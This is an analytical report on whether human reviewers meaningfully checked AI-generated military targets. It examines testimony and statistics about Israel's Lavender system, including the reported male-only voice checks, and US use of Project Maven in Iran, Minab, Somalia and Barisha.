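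The testimony therefore suggests that, from about the third week of the war, reviewers checked only that junior targets were male. It doesn't establish how long this lasted or how many strikes followed.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of these claims. Their fullest reply, IDF (2024), dates from June 2024 and was last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that the database is a list of people the army may attack.

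According to the statement, several people must agree before a person becomes a target. An intelligence analyst must first identify the person as a lawful target under the Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure. A lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone taking a direct part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. Finally, an operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice and assessing the expected civilian harm from that strike. The statement also says that being listed in Lavender can't be the only reason for targeting someone.

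The military has given much the same account since the first reports. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. If analysts did this for everyone Lavender marked, the charge of rubber-stamping would be false.

But the statement's account of review is almost entirely about what the procedures require, permit or forbid. It omits how many people listed in Lavender the analysts examined, how many they rejected and how long they took. An army could publish these figures without revealing any intelligence.

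The statement is also vaguer about Lavender than about Habsora, or The Gospel, a system that suggests buildings and other objects to attack. It says analysts must independently and thoroughly examine the basis of each Habsora suggestion, but says only that a Lavender listing isn't enough by itself. It doesn't specify what an analyst has to look at before accepting someone from Lavender. Read literally, a listing plus a check that the person is male would be enough, though this reading is probably unfair because the general procedure applies to every target.

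The officers say the army itself authorised the automatic use of Lavender's lists and told them to treat its output essentially as an order, so they aren't describing people who skipped required checks. The military denies that such orders existed. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports the military's reply to a documentary that Yuval Abraham made with Rachel Szor. In that reply, the military says that AI has never independently selected targets and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them. Neither side has published the orders in force in late 2023.

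The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This part of its denial is hard to believe. The head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave a lecture in 2023, which Abraham obtained, describing software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set the threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. A later account in the NZ Herald also describes Lavender as using a percentage score to predict whether someone belongs to a militant group.

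### What the 90% measures

The random sample is the only measurement of accuracy in the testimony, and it measures the accuracy of the software, not the operators. Staff checked whether each of several hundred people marked by Lavender was affiliated with Hamas, and estimated π, the invalid share, at 10%. Abraham mentions no record of what operators had decided about the same people, so the sample can't be used to estimate h.

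The army probably needed a manual check because of how Lavender learns. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview that draws partly on +972's reporting, describes a method that starts from a few confirmed militants and compares everyone else with them. Everyone else's status is unknown, so no one can tell from the training data how many civilians resemble militants closely enough to pass the threshold.

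Sampling error is a fairly small problem. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the true accuracy was probably between 86% and 93%. With 900 people, the range would be 88% to 92%.

A bigger problem is that Abraham describes two standards for what counted as correct. He writes that the sample tested affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. The standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data and used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If 270 cases in a sample of 300 were counted as correct, but 30 of those were police officers and civil defence workers with no military role, then 60 of the 300, or 20%, would be invalid by the military's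 written standard.

The staff who did the checking may also have made mistakes, and the article doesn't describe what evidence they used. If they relied on the same misleading phone records as the software and recognised only half of the wrongly marked people, the true invalid share would again be 20%. If they recognised 90% of those people but also wrongly cleared 5% of real members, the true share would be about 6%.

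### Were 3,700 people wrongly marked?

Many accounts apply the 10% error rate to all 37,000 people. Global Player, for example, reported that Lavender had marked about 10% of its 37,000 potential targets in error. That would be about 3,700 people or, allowing for sampling error, between about 2,600 and 5,100 if the sample contained 300 people.

The calculation assumes that the sample came from the same list of 37,000, but B. said that the length of the list depended on the threshold. Nobody has reported the threshold at the time of the sample. Since 37,000 was the peak, the list can't have been longer when staff drew the sample, but it may have been shorter. In that case, the people added later had lower ratings and were probably more often civilians:

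| People on the list at the time of the sample (10% wrong) | Share wrong among those added later | Wrongly marked among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | None added | 3,700 |
| 15,000 | 20% | 5,900 |
| 15,000 | 30% | 8,100 |

The last two rows are invented, but they show that the changing threshold is more likely to make 3,700 too low than too high, unless the software had improved in the meantime. Mistakes in the manual check could make the figure too high or too low. The testimony therefore supports no claim stronger than "about 10% of the people on the list that staff sampled".

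None of these figures counts deaths, and nobody has reported how many of the marked people the army attacked. B. spoke of killing thousands of people, and another officer said he had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of homes. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports the army's statement that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That total doesn't separate people from buildings, and not every target came from Lavender, one of several digital tools in use. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four of them, including The Gospel.

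The error rate among people struck could also differ from the rate among people marked. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home. It would miss a fighter who stays in a tunnel but send alerts for a wrongly marked police officer who sleeps at home every night. Suppose 900 of 1,000 marked people are fighters, and half of them come home during the tracking, along with all 100 wrongly marked people. The software would then send alerts for 450 fighters and 100 others, so about 18% of potential strikes would be aimed at the wrong person.

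The error rate among those struck could equally be lower than 10%. B. complained that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers, and said it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, so the officers reviewing targets may have passed over some of these people. Either way, the figure of 3,700 excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on someone else.

### The male-only check

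B. said that it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is male or female. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. People in Gaza often passed their phones on during the war, and an operator who heard a woman because a fighter had given his phone to his wife would reject the nomination. The check could not catch the error if he had given it to his son or brother, because the operator would hear a man and approve the nomination. According to B., phones that had passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

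Nobody has reported how many women Lavender marked. Suppose that 2% of nominations are women, all of them invalid, and another 8% are men who don't belong to the military wing. The operator rejects every woman and approves every man:

| Group | Nominations | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Wrongly marked men | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| All invalid nominations | 100 | 20 | 20% |
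| Valid nominations | 900 | 0 | 0% |

The pooled h is 20% and f is 0. With the usual correction for a rate of 0, f becomes 0.00056, and then:

d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.00056) = −0.84 + 3.26 = 2.42

This is higher than the 2.07 of the operator in the earlier decision table, who caught twice as many invalid nominations, and it would look like good judgement in an audit. But among men, the operator here rejects nobody, so h is zero and d′ is zero by the usual convention.

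The pooled d′ is high mainly because nearly all women on the list are easy to recognise and all of them are invalid, not because of the correction for zero rates. If the operator misses one of the 20 women and mistakes 1% of the men for women, no correction is necessary, and the pooled d′ is still about 1.5. Among men, h and f are both 1%, so d′ is again 0. An auditor would have to calculate h separately for each kind of error to see that the operator never recognises the most common one.

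The check also does little to reduce the number of invalid targets. In the example, the invalid share falls from 10% of nominations to 8.2% of approvals (80 of 980). If the army lowered the threshold and the software marked more male police officers by mistake, the operator would approve them all.

Even a perfect check of membership wouldn't show whether the person was at home. One officer told Abraham about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., by which time he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Another officer said he had attacked homes many times when the target was out. If a valid target must be present at the location, these targets were invalid, and checking the target's voice earlier in the evening could not have prevented the strikes.

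### Why only 20 seconds?

Twenty seconds is enough to recognise a man's voice but not to examine a file. The reported instructions explain B.'s short checks better than lack of time does, because nobody required him to look at the intelligence behind the software's choice. He said that he checked dozens of targets a day, and even 90 checks of 20 seconds would take only half an hour, though he surely had other duties, such as estimating civilian deaths after the check.

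Another officer argued that there is no time in war to examine every target. Whether there is time depends on staffing, which the army hasn't disclosed. Fifty analysts working 12-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in a little over ten days. An analyst might not be able to establish in ten minutes that someone belongs to an armed group, but could look for signs that a phone had changed hands.

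The officers also offered a statistical defence. One described a protocol under which they went ahead without being sure about a particular target, because the software was right often enough overall. In the example above, 900 of the 980 men are members. Approving them all is better than rejecting them all unless wrongly approving a civilian is more than about 11 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a fighter.

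This argument omits the option of reading the file. It would be convincing if reviewers couldn't tell the 80 from the 900 by checking further, but B. knew the most common mistake and therefore what to look for. The figure of 11 also leaves out everyone else in the house. Officers reported that 20 civilian deaths were allowed per junior militant, but the military denies that its directives ever allowed a fixed number.

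The operators may have been able to tell members from civilians. B. noticed the police officers and civil defence workers who appeared among the nominations when the threshold fell, so he could recognise at least some bad ones. He didn't say whether he rejected them. He said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval, but that describes the job the army gave him, not what he could have done with a file and more time.

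### Corroboration and criticism

Later reporting supports parts of the story. Common Dreams cites a New York Times investigation which found that, after 7 October, mid-ranking officers could order strikes on any fighter, however junior. B. said that commanders shouted at his unit to bring more targets, and Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure from the highest level. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

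The two reports make it more believable that the army cut back its review, since it wanted more targets than its existing process could supply. Neither is evidence of how long operators spent on each person or what they checked.

Abraham and Szor (2026) say in their documentary *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. These 24 may include some of the six sources for the original article, because the film and the article share a journalist and the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports. It would therefore be a mistake to count the article and the film as 30 independent witnesses.

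Outside experts have mostly analysed the same testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the software while it was in use. If the officers are right that the army stopped assessing whom it killed in strikes on junior targets, it also lost an obvious source of corrections. Operators couldn't have learned from their mistakes either. One source said that after such a strike, his unit heard only whether the building had blown up.

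The military told Ben Kimon that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes, and that these assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents. Both accounts could be true. Even 500 reviews would be only 3% of the 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days, and the war lasted far longer. The military also chose which incidents to review, so they aren't a random sample.

Critics question the witnesses as well as their claims. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it couldn't verify their accounts. In a Hebrew commentary, Fabian (2026) accuses the film of relying on dubious sources and taking material out of context. The commentary's title calls both the film's accusations and its journalistic failures serious. Anonymity is understandable when soldiers fear retaliation, but it prevents outsiders from checking where B. served, when, and how many targets he reviewed.

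The military's best objection is that most of the people in the film knew only the early intelligence stages of targeting, not the longer process of planning and approving strikes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) relays a similar argument by Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that such tools are only a preliminary step before people review the target. Someone who works at the start of a process may well be wrong about the end of it, and a later reviewer could have stopped targets that B. had approved.

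However, the army decides at the early stage whether someone belongs to an armed group. If B. didn't check membership, his h for wrongly marked men was zero whatever his superiors did afterwards. A later review would have had to look at membership again to correct his mistakes. According to B., the remaining step after his check was to examine the expected civilian deaths. That could cancel a strike on a house full of children, whether the target was a fighter or a wrongly marked man. On the film's Hebrew website, Abraham and Szor also describe the 24 as coming from both intelligence and the direction of fire, so the objection may not apply to all of them.

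### Which claim of rubber-stamping does the testimony support?

People who say that Israeli officers rubber-stamped Lavender's targets can mean several things:

| Claim | Support in the testimony |
|---|---|
| Officers approved every nomination | Weak. They reportedly rejected women, and the expected civilian deaths could stop a strike |
| Officers were unable to tell members from civilians | None. Nobody tested this, and B. could recognise some bad nominations |
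| Officers reviewed all targets this way throughout the war | Contradicted. The officers describe fuller checks at first, and for senior commanders |
| Officers approved men marked as junior militants whether or not they were members | Fairly strong for some officers, from about the third week of the war |

The last claim meets this report's definition of rubber-stamping because it describes approval that didn't depend on whether the target was valid. It is probably true of B. and of others who followed the same protocol. The main evidence is that several officers described the rule and one described applying it himself. The military's reply raises doubt, but would raise more if it included any record of analysts rejecting men whom Lavender had marked.

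The testimony doesn't establish how many officers worked this way or when they stopped. No one has published how many people they reviewed, how many they rejected, or how many the army then struck. The share of those struck who were invalid targets is also unknown. It can't be inferred from the later finding that about 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians, because that figure includes bystanders.

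The male-only check is therefore much better evidence about h than about the number of victims. In the example, 8.2% of the men who passed the check were wrongly marked. At that rate, operators would have approved about 80 wrongly marked men if they reviewed 1,000 men and about 2,500 if they reviewed 30,000.

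## What do the reports on US use of Maven add?

The reports on Maven describe the software, the pace of strikes and some of the people killed, but include little about how anyone reviewed the targets. The reports on Lavender at least contain one officer's description of his own checks.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the weapons available, order a strike and watch the result in the same program. The system also uses language models, so far Anthropic's Claude,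 to search and analyse documents.

Analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels, and CSIS writes that the system makes this "quick and straightforward". But confirming that a yellow box contains a truck doesn't establish that the truck is a lawful target. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions without making them worse, but gives no error rates. Its best evidence is an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison shows a striking gain in efficiency, but not how many wrong targets either group approved.

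### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 after a month.

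A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone spent on each target. Review time depends on how many people did the work and when they started. The table assumes that one person reviews each of 1,000 targets and that the reviewers do nothing else:

| Reviewers | Time each person worked | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One 12-hour shift | 14 minutes |
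| 20 | Two 12-hour shifts | 29 minutes |
| 200 | Two 12-hour shifts | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 | Two 12-hour shifts | 48 hours |

The Pentagon hasn't disclosed which row is closest. Much of the work probably took place before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list of fixed targets that the US military had compiled over decades, that lawyers scrutinised, and that reviewers checked again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Long preparation doesn't prove careful review, because a building's use can change while its file sits on a list for years.

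The number of strikes also doesn't show how many nominations operators rejected. If operators approved 1,000 nominations, for example, they could have approved 95% of 1,050 or 20% of 5,000.

It isn't clear how many of the targets came from software. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven also matched military units to targets and proposed ways to attack them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven could therefore have "helped strike" a target that people had chosen years earlier. The 1,000 targets struck and the 1,000 suggested are probably two versions of the same figure, so an approval rate of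 about 100% calculated from them would be unreliable.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. He is probably right that volume matters. If nominations increase tenfold while the invalid share and the catch rate stay the same, operators approve ten times as many invalid targets. But he gave no measurement of either rate.

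### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US intelligence had listed the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The school was an invalid target if a building must be in military use to be a valid one.

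The accounts of what went wrong differ mainly on what the reviewers could have known. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Reviewers who didn't compare old and new images would have had little reason for doubt. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but that the note never reached the people who needed it. By these accounts, the reviewers lacked information that would have distinguished the school from a military building, though an internet search could have supplied it.

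Later reports suggest that there was a warning. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. It looks more as if officials were ready to approve targets than unable to see a problem. How damning this is depends on how common the alerts were. Ignoring them is much harder to excuse if only five of the first 1,000 targets had one than if 400 did, because an alert that common would reveal little about any particular building.

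In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

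These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have left an outdated entry on the list, Maven may have recommended it, and officials may have skipped the recheck. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he was right, the strike went ahead with human approval.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an administrative investigation, which usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action (Reuters, 2026). Investigators submitted their findings in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation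 Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon hadn't released them by 26 November.

Even a full account of the Minab strike wouldn't give an error rate. One invalid target among 1,000 struck on the first day means that at least 0.1% were invalid. If operators approved 99% of nominations, they rejected about ten to arrive at 1,000. They could then have caught ten of 11 invalid nominations, or 91%, if all ten rejections were right and Minab was the only mistake, or none if all ten rejections were wrong.

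There is also no reason to think Minab was the only mistake. If US forces had hit an empty warehouse that they mistook for a weapons store, the strike would have attracted much less attention than one on a school.

### Somalia before and after Maven

An analysis of a longer period appeared in November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the article with Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the table adds deaths per strike:

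| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he doesn't claim that it caused the increase. The article names other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

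More frequent strikes account for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the higher number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. A critic of Maven could reply that finding more targets is one of its purposes, so the software may have caused part of the increase in strikes.

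The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the shares were about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in four even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes too. Maven arrived about nine months later, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would reduce this problem, but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

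The new rules also changed who counted as a valid target. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could previously target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States, but afterwards could target anyone they judged to be a member. Under US policy, a person who was an invalid target in February 2017 could therefore be a valid one in April, even if the software and the operator had not changed.

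Reporting is another source of error. Airwars combines military statements with local news, social media and other material, according to The Intercept (2020), so its counts depend partly on who was reporting from each area. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its own attacks. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes an alleged strike in the village of Illimey in early December 2017, almost exactly when Maven arrived. Witnesses and a local official said it killed five civilians, but the US military released no record of it. If Airwars' minimum includes those five deaths, moving them from one period to the other would change the threefold rise to about 2.5-fold or 4.2-fold, depending on the direction.

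Most importantly, nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Suppose Maven contributed to 31 of the 153 later strikes, and 31 of the 153 harmed civilians. Those totals would be the same whether every Maven strike harmed civilians or none did.

Even with that information, civilian harm would not measure the operators' catch rate or the invalid share. If Maven had halved the number of wrong people targeted while the looser rules allowed strikes near more bystanders, civilian deaths could still have risen. Some invalid targets may also be missing from the count. The Intercept (2019) described a military review that classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although that person apparently wasn't "associated with al Shabaab".

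Bot Mutiny also cites *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. The figure may mostly reflect vehicles and people that the software failed to notice, which never became nominations, so it doesn't show that 70% of nominations were invalid. It also isn't specific to Somalia, where the developers had collected thousands of hours of drone footage to train the models.

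### The vehicle at Barisha

Manson's book also revealed Maven's part in a disputed strike in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi's account for Airwars, says Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

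Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Seven years after the strike, there is still no agreement on whether the target was valid, even though a witness survived and the place and time are known.

The software seems to have made a correct detection, since there really was a vehicle. The commander had to judge separately, during a raid, whether the people inside were taking part in the fighting. An evaluation that scored only detection would count this as a success for Maven. To score whether the target was valid, evaluators would have to accept Barakat's account, accept the military's or leave the case undecided.

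Barisha also shows how better detection can lead to more mistakes. When people overlook a vehicle, nobody has to decide whether to attack it. Once software finds it, the outcome depends on the commander's judgement, which may be no better than before.

### Does human approval amount to control?

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early days, had told Albergotti in March that people could come to rely too much on the software and cut short "critical human review".

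Supporters of the technology think it can improve human judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, another early leader of the project, who said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that collects the data could give them far more time to think. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs an institutional commitment to doing so.

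Staffing determines whether analysts get more time for each target. Suppose the software did all the collecting, so that each analyst had 33 times as much time for analysis. If 20 people then did the work of 2,000, each would handle 100 times as many targets, and each target would get about a third as much analysis time as before. With about 60 people, the time per target would be unchanged. Cukor's percentages are rough, and not all of the 2,000 were analysts, but the calculation shows that the same software could make review either more thorough or more superficial.

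The critics are right that a signature doesn't prove human control, and no published figure shows whether Maven's operators are more likely to reject invalid target nominations than valid ones.

### Which records would help?

The Pentagon may already hold some of the evidence, since its software produces alerts and processes orders. Several records would allow stronger conclusions than the number of strikes:

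| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Whether each target came from an old list, an image detection or a language model | Which approvals tested an operator's ability to catch software errors |
| Nominations approved, rejected, returned and withdrawn, with staff numbers and review times | The approval rate and how much checking was possible |
| Every alert about old intelligence and who overrode it | Whether Minab was an exception or normal practice |
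| Whether Maven contributed to each strike in Somalia | How Maven strikes compared with others in the same months under the same rules |
| The footage and second review from Barisha | What the commander could see before the attack |

Estimating the catch rate would also require a random audit of approvals and rejections, which should be easier for buildings than for people. A rejected building usually stays in place, and dated satellite images can show what the site looked like on the day of the decision. For the first day of the Iran war, investigators could check every target for which somebody overrode an alert, plus random samples of the other approvals and of the rejections. They would also need local records and school websites, because the old target list identified the school in Minab as a naval base.
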